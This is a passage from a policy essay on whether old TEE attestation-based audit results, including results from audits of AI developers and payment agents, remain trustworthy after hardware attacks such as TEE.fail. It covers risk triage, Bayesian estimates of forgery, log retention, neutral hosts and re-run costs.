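Russinovich and colleagues call attestation reports "proofs" but concede that "argument" or "evidence" may be more accurate. Evidence can be strong or weak, so a relying party can trust a report partially.

Under the test in *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023), a TEE is still worth using if finding and exploiting a flaw would cost an attacker more than the attacker would gain. The same test works for old audit results. Since TEE.fail, forging a result has cost less than a company would gain from almost any important audit finding that clears it.

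Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, has reasoned in this way about its own products. Its *T-time attack analysis* covers an attack that might recover data from some programs inside TDX. The attacker would need full control of the host, so Flashbots, which trusts its cloud providers, concluded that its products were not directly affected. Flashbots also said that TEE.fail and similar attacks fell within its planned threat model and compromised no production systems. These were decisions about systems in use, so they too only imply a position on past results. Audit standards and courts come closer to addressing past results, since both allow judgment about how much weight a piece of evidence deserves.

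Judging each case takes longer than applying a flat rule, and two regulators may disagree. The person judging may also want a particular answer. Flashbots and Secret Labs each assessed their own systems and found little to worry about. The auditor or the relying party should therefore decide whether an audit result still counts as evidence, not the company that the result clears.

Rejecting all past results is sensible when an audit costs almost nothing to repeat. Judging results by risk is better when they are expensive or impossible to reproduce, provided the relying party asks the same questions in the same order each time.

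### What did the flaw give an attacker?

If the flaw only leaked data, the finding stands unless the leak included a key that the finding depends on. Flashbots analysed an attack that works on code whose running time depends on the data it processes, so it decided to review how its own programs generate keys and handle secrets, even though it thought the attack did not directly affect them.

A leak can breach privacy even if the audit's finding is still true. The payments company agreed to the query on the understanding that nobody would see its payments. If somebody used an attack like *SKYFALL* to read the logs, the company has to work out whose details leaked and whether to tell them.

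Forgery and leaks also have different suspects. Imamura observes that a developer who hosts its own audit may want to forge the result, while an outside host may want to steal the developer's private material. An investigation into whether a finding is true should therefore start with the audited company, and an investigation into a leak should start with whoever ran the machine.

### Did anyone with access gain from a false result?

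In the payments case, the company had the motive, and the access too if it owned the server, while a cloud provider had access but little motive. The essay on permissionless TEEs quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that a large provider wouldn't order its staff to steal from customers because one whistleblower could destroy the business. Governments can compel a provider to cooperate, and the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. But a government that does this usually wants the data, so compulsion is a much greater threat to an audit's privacy than to the accuracy of its result.

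The provider's lack of motive helps only if the report came from the provider. When the essay appeared, a TDX report from Google's cloud contained no Google signature tying it to a Google data centre, so a machine at home running Google's published firmware could produce an attestation that looked the same. Microsoft's Azure does supply a certificate showing that a machine runs in Azure. For a result from Google's cloud, the auditor needs some other record, such as the processor's certificate from the day of the audit.

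Guards and locks don't protect against a software attack such as Mior, so the relying party should ask who administered the host and whether the audited company had any influence over the administrators.

### Is there a timestamp from before the attack was feasible?

A relying party can't tell when someone secretly discovered an attack, but it can set a cut-off date for people who learned of the attack from publications. That date may be earlier than the disclosure of the particular attack.

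On 30 September 2025, four weeks before TEE.fail, researchers published a similar attack called WireTap. It extracted a signing key from SGX servers with older DDR4 memory in under 45 minutes, also with less than $1,000 of equipment. Secret Labs described TEE.fail as essentially an extension of WireTap to more processors. A skilled reader of the WireTap paper could have started work on TDX before TEE.fail came out, so a cautious regulator would use 30 September as the cut-off for TDX reports. That would exclude a report timestamped 15 October, which would pass if the cut-off were TEE.fail's publication date.

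*Risk Analysis* suggests assuming that states know of processor flaws that nobody has disclosed. On that assumption, a timestamp from before a flaw was disclosed is little evidence that an audit of a state's own weapons laboratory was sound. It remains good evidence for an audit of a payments company, unless the company had help from a state or someone else who already knew of the flaw.

### Can somebody re-run the audit?

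To re-run an audit, the auditor checks that the logs' digest matches the one in the original finding, then runs the same query on them. If the old report was forged using the digest of the company's real logs, the re-run will expose any unapproved payments. If the forger used the digest of a doctored log, the re-run will again find none, and only outside records can reveal the problem.

TEE.fail has no fix, so re-running an audit on TDX requires the kind of neutral host Imamura recommends. The auditor should record the processor's certificate before the run and get a timestamp immediately after it.

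This question comes fourth because a re-run, even one that takes little computing, requires putting private logs into another TEE, which could leak them. A relying party shouldn't impose that risk on a company whose result already counts as evidence for other reasons.

### Does other evidence agree?

Bank statements, approval emails and interviews with the people who approved the payments can all support a finding. A second attestation from another vendor's hardware can also support it. The permissionless TEE essay points out that when several operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy.

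The additional evidence has to be independent of whoever might have forged the first report. A second TDX server in the company's own basement adds almost nothing, since a company able to attack one could attack both. The same applies to approval records that the company can edit. A bank's own record of the payments is much better, though it shows only that the payments happened, not that a human approved them.

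### Common cases and verdicts

The table applies the questions to common combinations. A withdrawn result is one that nobody should rely on any longer, though its finding may be true.

| Situation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw only leaked data, and no signing key was among it | Stands | Nobody could have used the flaw to change the finding; a privacy breach needs its own investigation |
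| Forgery was possible, but the finding is against the interest of everyone with access | Stands | Nobody who could forge it had a reason to |
| Clean finding from the company's own server, timestamped before any similar attack was public | Stands with less weight | The company would have had to discover the attack itself or hear of it early |
| Clean finding with no early timestamp, from a neutral host's server whose certificate the auditor recorded | Stands with less weight | The company gained from the finding but probably couldn't reach that server |
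| Clean finding from the company's own server, no early timestamp, logs still available | Suspended until a re-run | The company had the means and the motive, and a re-run can settle the question |
| The same, but the logs are gone and independent records agree | Stands with less weight | The finding now rests mainly on those records |
| The same, but the logs are gone and there are no independent records | Withdrawn | Only the doubtful attestation supports the finding |
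| Any finding signed with a key that has become public, without a timestamp from before the theft | Withdrawn | Anyone could have signed it |
| A re-run on the same logs gives a different answer | Withdrawn | The old finding is wrong about those logs, whatever the cause |

The row that applies to the payments finding depends on what evidence the regulator has. If the company owned the server and the regulator logged the report on arrival in September 2025, the finding still counts, but with less weight. If the earliest independent record of the report is from December 2025, the regulator should suspend the finding and ask for the logs. If the company has deleted the logs, the verdict depends on whether independent records support the finding.

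### How much is a clean report worth?

A little arithmetic shows why the motive and means to forge matter so much. Let v be the chance, before anyone sees the report, that the company made payments without approval. Let f be the chance that a company with such a violation would forge a clean report. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a violation given a clean report is

```
P(violation | clean) = v f / ( v f + 1 − v )
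```

The formula assumes that every company without a violation gets a clean report, that an honest audit catches every violation, and that companies can't hide an adverse report.

Now take 1,000 companies with v = 0.10, an invented figure. Nine hundred have done nothing wrong and get clean reports. The other 100 have violations, and the number that also show clean reports depends on f:

| f | Clean reports | Clean reports that hide a violation | Chance of a violation given a clean report |
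|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 901 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If 1% of guilty companies forge a clean report (f = 0.01), a clean report cuts the chance of a violation from 10% to about 0.1%. If all of them forge one (f = 1), every company has a clean report and the regulator learns nothing from reading one.

f is the chance that a guilty company had a working attack by the date of the report, multiplied by the chance that it would use one. A timestamp affects the first factor. Suppose half of guilty companies would forge a report if they could. If only 0.5% of them could have had the attack before it became public, f is 0.0025 and the chance of a violation is about 0.03%. If 40% could have had it after publication, f is 0.2 and the chance is 2.2%.

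Other evidence reduces the risk further. Suppose f is 0.5 and the auditor also checks a sample of payments against independent approval records, and the sample would miss a violation one time in five. Of the 50 forgers in the table, ten would also pass this second check. The chance of a violation falls from 5.3% to 1.1%, as long as the forgers can't influence the sample.

### Findings against the operator's interest

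A flaw that badly weakens a clean finding may barely affect an adverse one, because a company has little reason to forge a report that incriminates it. If the query had found 14 unapproved payments, the company would probably not have forged that result. In the example with 1,000 companies, forgery reduces the number of adverse reports, but those that remain are all true.

This holds only if nobody else forges adverse reports. A rival or a blackmailer might, and the effect could be large because there are so many innocent companies. If f is 0.5 and somebody frames 1% of the 900 innocent companies, there are 50 true adverse reports and nine false ones, so only about 85% of adverse reports are correct. But a framed company, like an Estonian cardholder with a forged signature, has a strong reason to object, and it can hand over its logs and demand a re-run.

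The relying party also has to work out whose interests a finding goes against. A report that blames one employee for the unapproved payments may suit the company, and so may a report of 14 unapproved payments if the real number was 1,400. The regulator can treat the second report as good evidence of at least 14 violations but weak evidence that there were no more.

### The objection that nobody can estimate f

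Nobody has a reliable figure for f. Successful forgeries leave few traces, so counting the detected ones would give far too low a number, and companies won't answer a survey about forgery honestly. A regulator who writes "f = 0.01" is making a guess look precise, and one who wants to keep a result can always choose a small enough number.

This is a good objection to quoting 5.3% in a decision, but a weaker one to the method, because a relying party can often decide with only a rough bound on f. Since f can't exceed 1, the chance of a violation after a clean report is at most v. If the regulator would have accepted that risk without any audit, it can accept it now.

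Otherwise, the regulator can ask how large f would have to be to change its decision. Suppose that wrongly relying on the finding would cost $2 million and a conclusive re-run would cost $20,000. The re-run is then worthwhile if the chance of a violation is above 1%. With t for that threshold, rearranging the formula gives

```
f = t (1 − v) / ( v (1 − t) )
```

For t = 0.01, the results are:

| v | A re-run is worthwhile if f is above |
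|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49% |
| 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.30 | 2.4% |

With v = 0.10, the regulator only has to decide whether more than about one in eleven guilty companies would have forged the report. It would be hard to argue confidently that the share is lower than that if the company has its own server and the report first appeared after TEE.fail. A higher share would be hard to defend for a report timestamped a month before WireTap.

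Bounds also help a regulator with 200 old results and the budget to re-run 20. Even without a value of f for each company, the regulator can tell that a result from the company's own server is riskier than an otherwise similar one from a neutral host. The ranking becomes unclear when the differences conflict, such as when the result from the company's own server has an early timestamp and the one from the neutral host has a late one. The values of v, which are also guesses, may differ too. In those cases, the regulator can start by re-running the results where a mistake would do the most harm.

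## How should audit programmes plan for repeated hardware flaws?

An audit programme should assume that researchers will break its hardware while people still rely on its results. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) is Cybernetica's survey of attacks on SGX, and now covers TDX too. Cybernetica revised it four times between December 2021 and February 2025 and added at least two attacks each time, according to its change log. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks came later.

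Most of the regulator's difficulties with the payments report arise because nobody took certain steps in September 2025. These steps take little effort on the day of an audit, but some are impossible afterwards.

### Keeping the inputs for a re-run

The most useful precaution is to keep the logs, because auditors can then re-run the audit on sound hardware and replace the doubtful attestation. Keeping them takes storage, and somebody could steal the archive.

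Ordinary encryption is a better way to store the logs than SGX's sealing feature. As Kisand and Randmets explain, only the same enclave on the same platform can decrypt sealed data, so a re-run would need the server that is in doubt. TDX has no sealing feature. The company can instead encrypt the logs with a new key, split the key into two shares that are useless alone, and give one to the auditor and the other to an independent trustee such as a law firm. The auditor should also hold a copy of the encrypted file, so that the company can't prevent a re-run by losing its own. The new key needs to stay out of every TEE until the re-run, since a hardware flaw may have exposed any key used in the original audit.

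The query must also be repeatable. A program that reads today's date, calls an outside service or draws random numbers may give a different answer next year, so the date and random seed should be recorded inputs. Imamura recommends fixing the exact version of every library and using a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into an identical program each time. This advice is about the software under audit, but it also suits the audit program, because the re-run then has the same measurement as the original. Libraries that the program loads only at run time need to be archived separately.

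If a language model judges whether each approval was genuine, the auditor has to keep the model's weights and settings. Even then, a rerun may give slightly different answers, so the parties should agree beforehand how large a difference would contradict the old finding.

This work might take an engineer a few days per query. Re-running the query doesn't help if the log was doctored or the query was badly written, because the new result will contain the same error.

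### Deleting logs for privacy

Payment logs contain names and account numbers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and that limit still applies to encrypted data while somebody can obtain the key. The possibility that a flaw may be found later is a much better reason to keep logs for a fixed period in which somebody relies on the audit than to keep them forever.

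The EU's AI Act sets minimum periods. The text published in 2024 has these rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk:

| Records | Who keeps them | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that the system generates automatically | The provider and the organisation using the system, each for the logs it controls | Six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| Technical documentation, including signed test reports | The provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

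Neither rule applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them both. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An agent that decides who gets credit is clearly covered, but one that pays invoices doesn't obviously fall into either category.

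An attested test report could therefore be kept more than nine years longer than the logs behind it. If the payments company had followed the six-month minimum, it could have deleted its last audited logs at the end of February 2026. It would then have had four months after TEE.fail to re-run the audit, but no logs left to re-run it on when DDRop became public in September.

A programme can reduce the conflict by keeping less data. The payments query checks whether an approval exists, when it was given and whether a human gave it, but it doesn't need anybody's name. The company could replace names with random codes and drop the fields that the query doesn't use. It has to do this before the audit, because the digest in the report covers one exact file. A log without names is harder to compare with bank statements, so the company should let the auditor make that comparison before it removes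 the names.

The logs should expire on the same date as the result they support. On that date, the auditor and the trustee destroy their key shares, which makes every copy of the archived logs unreadable, including forgotten ones. Shortly before then, the auditor should check whether any known flaw warrants a re-run, since one won't be possible afterwards.

### Running an audit on two vendors' hardware

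For an important audit, the relying party can ask for one report from an Intel processor and another from an AMD processor, and accept the finding only if the two reports agree. This roughly doubles the computing required, and engineers have to maintain the program on both systems. It also gives an attacker two places to steal the logs from.

Using hardware from two vendors gives less protection than it appears to, because a company that has learned to attack one vendor's memory can probably learn to attack the other's. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer on both, although forging an AMD report requires a different attack, such as Mior.

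Suppose 40% of companies with something to hide could forge an Intel report, and 40% could forge an AMD one. If the two abilities were unrelated, only 16% could forge both. But if three quarters of the companies that could forge one could also forge the other, 30% could forge both, and requiring a second vendor's report would reduce the risk by only a quarter. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real overlap.

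Placing the two machines with different hosts helps more than using a second vendor, because the company then has to get access to two buildings or find substitutes that pass for both machines. The arrangement still fails if the log is false or the query has a bug, because both processors will produce the same wrong answer.

### Neutral hosts

Imamura's advice to use a neutral host assumes that the host has no reason to cheat. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) makes the same assumption about data centres, on the grounds that tampering would damage their reputation.

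The arrangement works well when a large cloud provider hosts an audit of an unrelated company's payments, but badly when the provider is also an AI developer and the audit concerns its own models. Such an audit should run in a competitor's data centre or in a room the regulator controls. The main expense is the ordinary price of renting a server, though the parties will also need some negotiation over whose server to use.

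A neutral host doesn't protect against its own administrators if a software attack such as Mior works on its machines. It also doesn't help if somebody extracted a processor's key before the host bought the processor.

### Checking where a machine is

The host's neutrality helps little unless the verifier can tell that the report came from one of the host's machines. Companies have developed several ways to prove this since 2025.

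Google's method is the simplest. According to Flashbots, the certificate that accompanies a TDX report contains an identifier for the processor's platform, and anyone can check whether that platform is Google's with a single web request to Google's public registry. Intel signs the certificate, so a forger who has extracted the key from a server at home can't swap in one of Google's identifiers. The method works only for Google's cloud. An auditor can try it on an old report, but the result shows only who owns the machine on the day of the lookup, and Google may remove retired machines from the registry. An auditor should therefore save the result on the day of the audit and timestamp it with everything else.

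Intel's ownership statements, which any provider can issue, work a little differently. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the steps:

1. The provider records the permanent identifiers of the machines it buys.
2. When it installs a machine, the machine generates a new identifier.
3. The provider signs a token saying that this identifier belongs to its inventory.
4. The machine includes the identifier in its attestation reports, and the verifier compares it with the token.

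Intel's approach requires little work from the provider, but it provides no evidence about the hypervisor. Flashbots' design, Data Center Execution Assurance, covers the hypervisor too. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that records which software a machine started with, and ties that record to the TEE's report. If a host tries to pass off another machine's report as its own, the records won't match. This design requires deeper integration with the host's systems. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who both work with Flashbots, think Intel's lighter approach may be enough when one company owns, houses and manages the machines, or when contracts bind the companies that do.

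Both approaches describe the inventory at only one moment. A corrupt operator could carry an approved server out of the building, and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that the server would keep passing the check until its token expired or the provider updated its records. Short-lived tokens reduce this risk but must be issued more often.

Smaller hosts may have no registry of their own. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared one that links the hardware identifiers of Intel and AMD machines to the buildings where they run. zkVerify (2025), a member, says that nobody can delete entries and that several members must check and sign each one. Before relying on the registry, an audit programme should find out what the members inspected and whether any of them has an interest in the machine.

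An audit programme needs far fewer machines than a blockchain network, so it has the easier option of accepting reports only from processors on a short list. Chuang and colleagues mention this as the stricter alternative to checking locations. A programme with 20 audit servers would list 20 certificates, and somebody could visit each building once a year to check that the server is still there.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for small queries

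With a zero-knowledge proof, the company would prove mathematically that a log with a certain digest contains no unapproved payment, without showing the log to anyone. The proof doesn't depend on trusting the processor, so TEE.fail, DDRop and any later attack on TEEs don't invalidate it.

Imamura rejects zero-knowledge proofs for compiling software, testing it with large numbers of random inputs and AI code review because they take too much computation. The computation needed to produce or check a proof, or the proof's size, grows with the complexity of the statement being proved. With many systems, an engineer also has to rewrite the check as arithmetic equations, often in a special language such as Circom. Newer systems can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, so the check does not need rewriting, but the proof still takes a lot of computation.

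The payments query is a good candidate for a proof because it only matches payments with approvals and counts what is left over. Hashing the log inside the proof would probably take more work than the matching. Some hash functions are designed for this purpose, and a programme that may want a proof later should use one to record a digest of the log on the day of the audit. The company could then produce the proof years afterwards instead of re-running the query in a TEE. This is especially useful for results that TEE.fail has put in doubt, because Intel has no repaired processor on which to re-run the queries.

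Benchmarking a large AI model takes far too much computation for this approach, and so does asking a language model whether an approval email looks genuine.

Zero-knowledge proofs also have weak points. An error in the equations can let someone prove a false statement. Some of the most efficient systems, including Groth16, need several parties to generate shared values at the start, and those parties could forge proofs if they all colluded. A proof about a log can also be valid even if the log was doctored.

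### Expiry dates and review triggers

Every clean result should have an expiry date, after which it needs a fresh review before anyone uses it for a new decision. The right period depends on the subject of the result. A benchmark score loses its value once the developer changes the model. A finding about payments in 2025 concerns events that won't change, so it should expire when the logs are deleted. Findings against a company should not expire, because hardware flaws barely weaken them and the company could escape them just by waiting.

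Intel advises services on how often to ask an SGX machine for a new attestation before trusting it with more secrets. It calls the interval arbitrary and ties it to the organisation's risk tolerance. It suggests once a day or once a week for a bank and up to 180 days for more tolerant organisations, and describes 30 days as typical. A new attestation provides no evidence about a query that ran last year, so these intervals can't serve as expiry dates for audit results. They are more useful as a schedule for auditing an AI agent that keeps making payments. If the query runs every 30 days on the newest logs and the audits rotate between servers, a later flaw on one server puts a month's finding in doubt instead of a year's.

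Some events should prompt a review before the expiry date:

| Event | What the auditor reviews |
|---|---|
| The chip maker announces a TCB recovery | Results from the processors it affects |
| Researchers publish a way to forge reports, whether or not a fix will follow | Results from every processor open to the attack |
| The chip maker revokes a certificate | Results that depend on that certificate |
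| The host reports a break-in or a missing server | Results from the machines involved |
| The chip maker corrects its version tables or verification software | Results that the auditor marked down because of the error |
| The logs are about to reach their deletion date | The result those logs support |

A programme that watched only for TCB recoveries would have missed both TEE.fail and DDRop. The programme should name someone to follow the research, because otherwise everyone will assume that a colleague is doing it.

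A trigger should start a review but never automatically withdraw a result. An automatic rule would have cancelled sound results because of the mistake in Intel's table 19 that Scott_R_Intel announced.

### Patch deadlines

Intel says it delays changes to its default tables partly because an immediate change could cut off a large share of a service's users. An audit is a single job with no such users, and the auditor can usually postpone it for a few weeks, so a programme can require the server to have every fix in the early table when the query runs. For the payments audit, waiting until the server's next planned restart would have avoided the OutOfDate verdict.

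Some audits can't wait, so the programme needs a limit on how outdated their servers may be. Intel's guide to Trust Authority has a sample policy that accepts an outdated platform until seven months after the date of its patch level.

The seven months run from the date of the installed patch level, not from the release of the missing fix. Intel says it recertifies a platform under the newest date when a recovery requires no changes to that platform. Recovery 19 required no changes to the payments server, so the server's patch level may have been dated 13 May 2025. In that case, the sample policy would have accepted the server until 13 December. If the patch level had kept its November 2024 date, the limit would have passed in June, before the audit. A contract that sets a seven-month limit should also specify the date from which it runs.

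The sample also uses the current time, so a report that passes on the day of the audit will fail when somebody checks it again a year later. For a filed result, the auditor has to enter the date of the audit instead. According to a comment in the sample, the platform must be both up to date and within the seven months, but the code accepts a platform that meets either condition.

Seven months is generous for an audit server. Sixty days after disclosure would be a reasonable limit, because computer makers have taken almost two months on average to release the necessary updates. After that, the host could still use the server for other work, but not for audits.

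### Who tells whom, and who pays

The host is usually the first to know about a late patch, a break-in or a server being removed from the building, so its contract should require it to tell the auditor within a few days. The auditor then informs everyone who relies on the affected results. To do this, the auditor needs a list of those users, so anyone who passes a result to another organisation should have to register the transfer. The first notice can be a short statement that a result is under review. The auditor should make sure the archived logs are safe before telling the company that a re-run is likely.

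State laws on AI in the United States are unlikely to force such notices. California's SB 53 requires the developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model or harm from a catastrophic risk, within 15 days. The news that somebody could have forged an old benchmark score would hardly qualify. SB 53 also requires developers who redact a published safety document to keep the unredacted text for five years. This helps in interpreting an old claim but doesn't preserve the test data behind it. New York's RAISE Act also centres on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, so the problem is most likely to arise there. An auditor who uses attested tests for those audits should settle storage, notice and payment in the contract.

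Deciding who should pay for re-runs is difficult because normally neither the auditor nor the audited company is at fault for the flaw. If the audited company pays for each re-run, honest companies bear the cost of Intel's mistakes. If the auditor pays, it has a reason to decide that a re-run isn't necessary. The chip maker is unlikely to pay for an attack that it regards as outside the protection it promised.

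A shared fund avoids most of this. Each company pays a small surcharge on its original audit, and the fund covers re-runs after a hardware flaw. It seems fair, though, for a company to pay for a re-run that contradicts its clean finding, and for a host that missed a patch deadline to pay for any re-run the delay causes. A company that deletes its logs early shouldn't pay, but it should lose its audit result if no other evidence supports it.

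### How much work this would be

Suppose a programme completes 200 audits a year and people rely on each result for three years. It will then have 600 live results. If there are two recovery events a year and each affects a third of the results, the auditors have 400 reviews a year:

```
200 × 3 = 600 live results
600 × 1/3 × 2 = 400 reviews a year
```

In its first year, the programme has an average of 100 live results and about 67 reviews. The number of reviews rises to 200 in the second year and 333 in the third, then levels off at 400 a year from the fourth. A budget based on a pilot year would be far too small for later years.

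Re-running all 400 audits at $20,000 each, the figure used earlier for a conclusive re-run, would cost $8 million a year, or $40,000 for every new audit. The triage questions from the previous section bring this down a great deal. With invented but plausible proportions, the numbers might be:

| Step | Results that still need attention |
|---|---|
| Reviews in a year | 400 |
| One of the two events only leaked data, so its results stand | 200 |
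| A tenth of the rest are findings against the company, which stand | 180 |
| Four fifths ran at a neutral host on a listed processor, and stand with less weight | 36 |
| A third of the others have a timestamp from before any similar attack was public | 24 |
| For four of these the logs are gone, so the auditor looks for other records | 20 re-runs |

Twenty re-runs cost $400,000, so the surcharge on each audit would be $2,000. The large reduction comes from the neutral hosts. If every company ran its audits on its own server, the fourth step would remove nothing, leaving 100 re-runs at the same proportions.

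The auditors also have to make far fewer than 400 decisions. One person can determine what a flaw gives an attacker once for each event, because the answer depends on the flaw and not on the individual result. Software can do most of the remaining sorting if the programme has recorded the processor model, patch level, certificate, host, timestamp and log deletion date for every result. That leaves perhaps 36 results for a person to examine closely. Doing all 400 reviews by hand, at two hours each, would take 800 hours, about half of one employee's year.

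The assumption that each event affects a third of the results could easily be too low. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five recoveries over two years, and three of them affected the 5th-generation Xeon. A programme that ran everything on that processor would have had 1.5 events a year, each affecting all 600 results, for a total of 900 reviews a year.

Attacks that lead to no recovery also add work, and they come without warning. If another attack like TEE.fail put all 600 results in doubt at once, the same proportions would leave 60 to re-run. A team that can re-run two a week would need about seven months. It should start with the results where a mistake would do the most harm, and tell the parties relying on the rest roughly how long they will wait.

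### The end of SGX

Hardware also becomes obsolete. In October 2026 Intel announced that its unreleased Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last with SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the company will concentrate on TDX and support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, reports that Intel has promised security updates for the same period.

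An SGX result from 2026 that is valid for three years will expire before SGX support ends. But a test report that a company must keep for ten years will outlast that support, and a result used as evidence in a long lawsuit may too.

Old results become harder to interpret once support for the hardware ends. Under Intel's end-of-servicing rules, the status of every machine of that type gets worse, whatever its condition, and the advisories that would help an auditor tell a serious problem from a trivial one stop appearing. A programme should do a last full review shortly before support ends, archive the final tables, and then rely on published research.

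Intel says it may offer extended servicing for some processors, for a fee, after ordinary updates end. An auditor with many results on one type of machine should ask whether the host intends to pay for it.

Intel can also switch off the services that verify old reports, as it did with its EPID service. Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3* that Intel had postponed the end date for two old versions of its collateral service by two weeks, to 13 May 2026. The extension is little help to anyone who needs to verify a report years later and finds that nobody saved the files.

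Re-runs will also become harder. A program written for SGX has to be adapted for TDX, and the new version will have a different measurement, so a verifier must establish again that it performs the same query. The verifier will also have more to check because, as Kisand and Randmets point out, an SGX enclave can be small, whereas a TDX virtual machine usually contains a whole operating system and many third-party programs. Auditors with SGX results should adapt their queries while they still have working SGX servers, so that they can run both versions on the same logs and confirm that the answers agree.

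TDX will have to change too. Its quoting enclave runs in SGX, so processors without SGX will need another way to sign TDX reports. Verifiers will need new software to check those reports, and should keep the old software for as long as anyone relies on the older reports.
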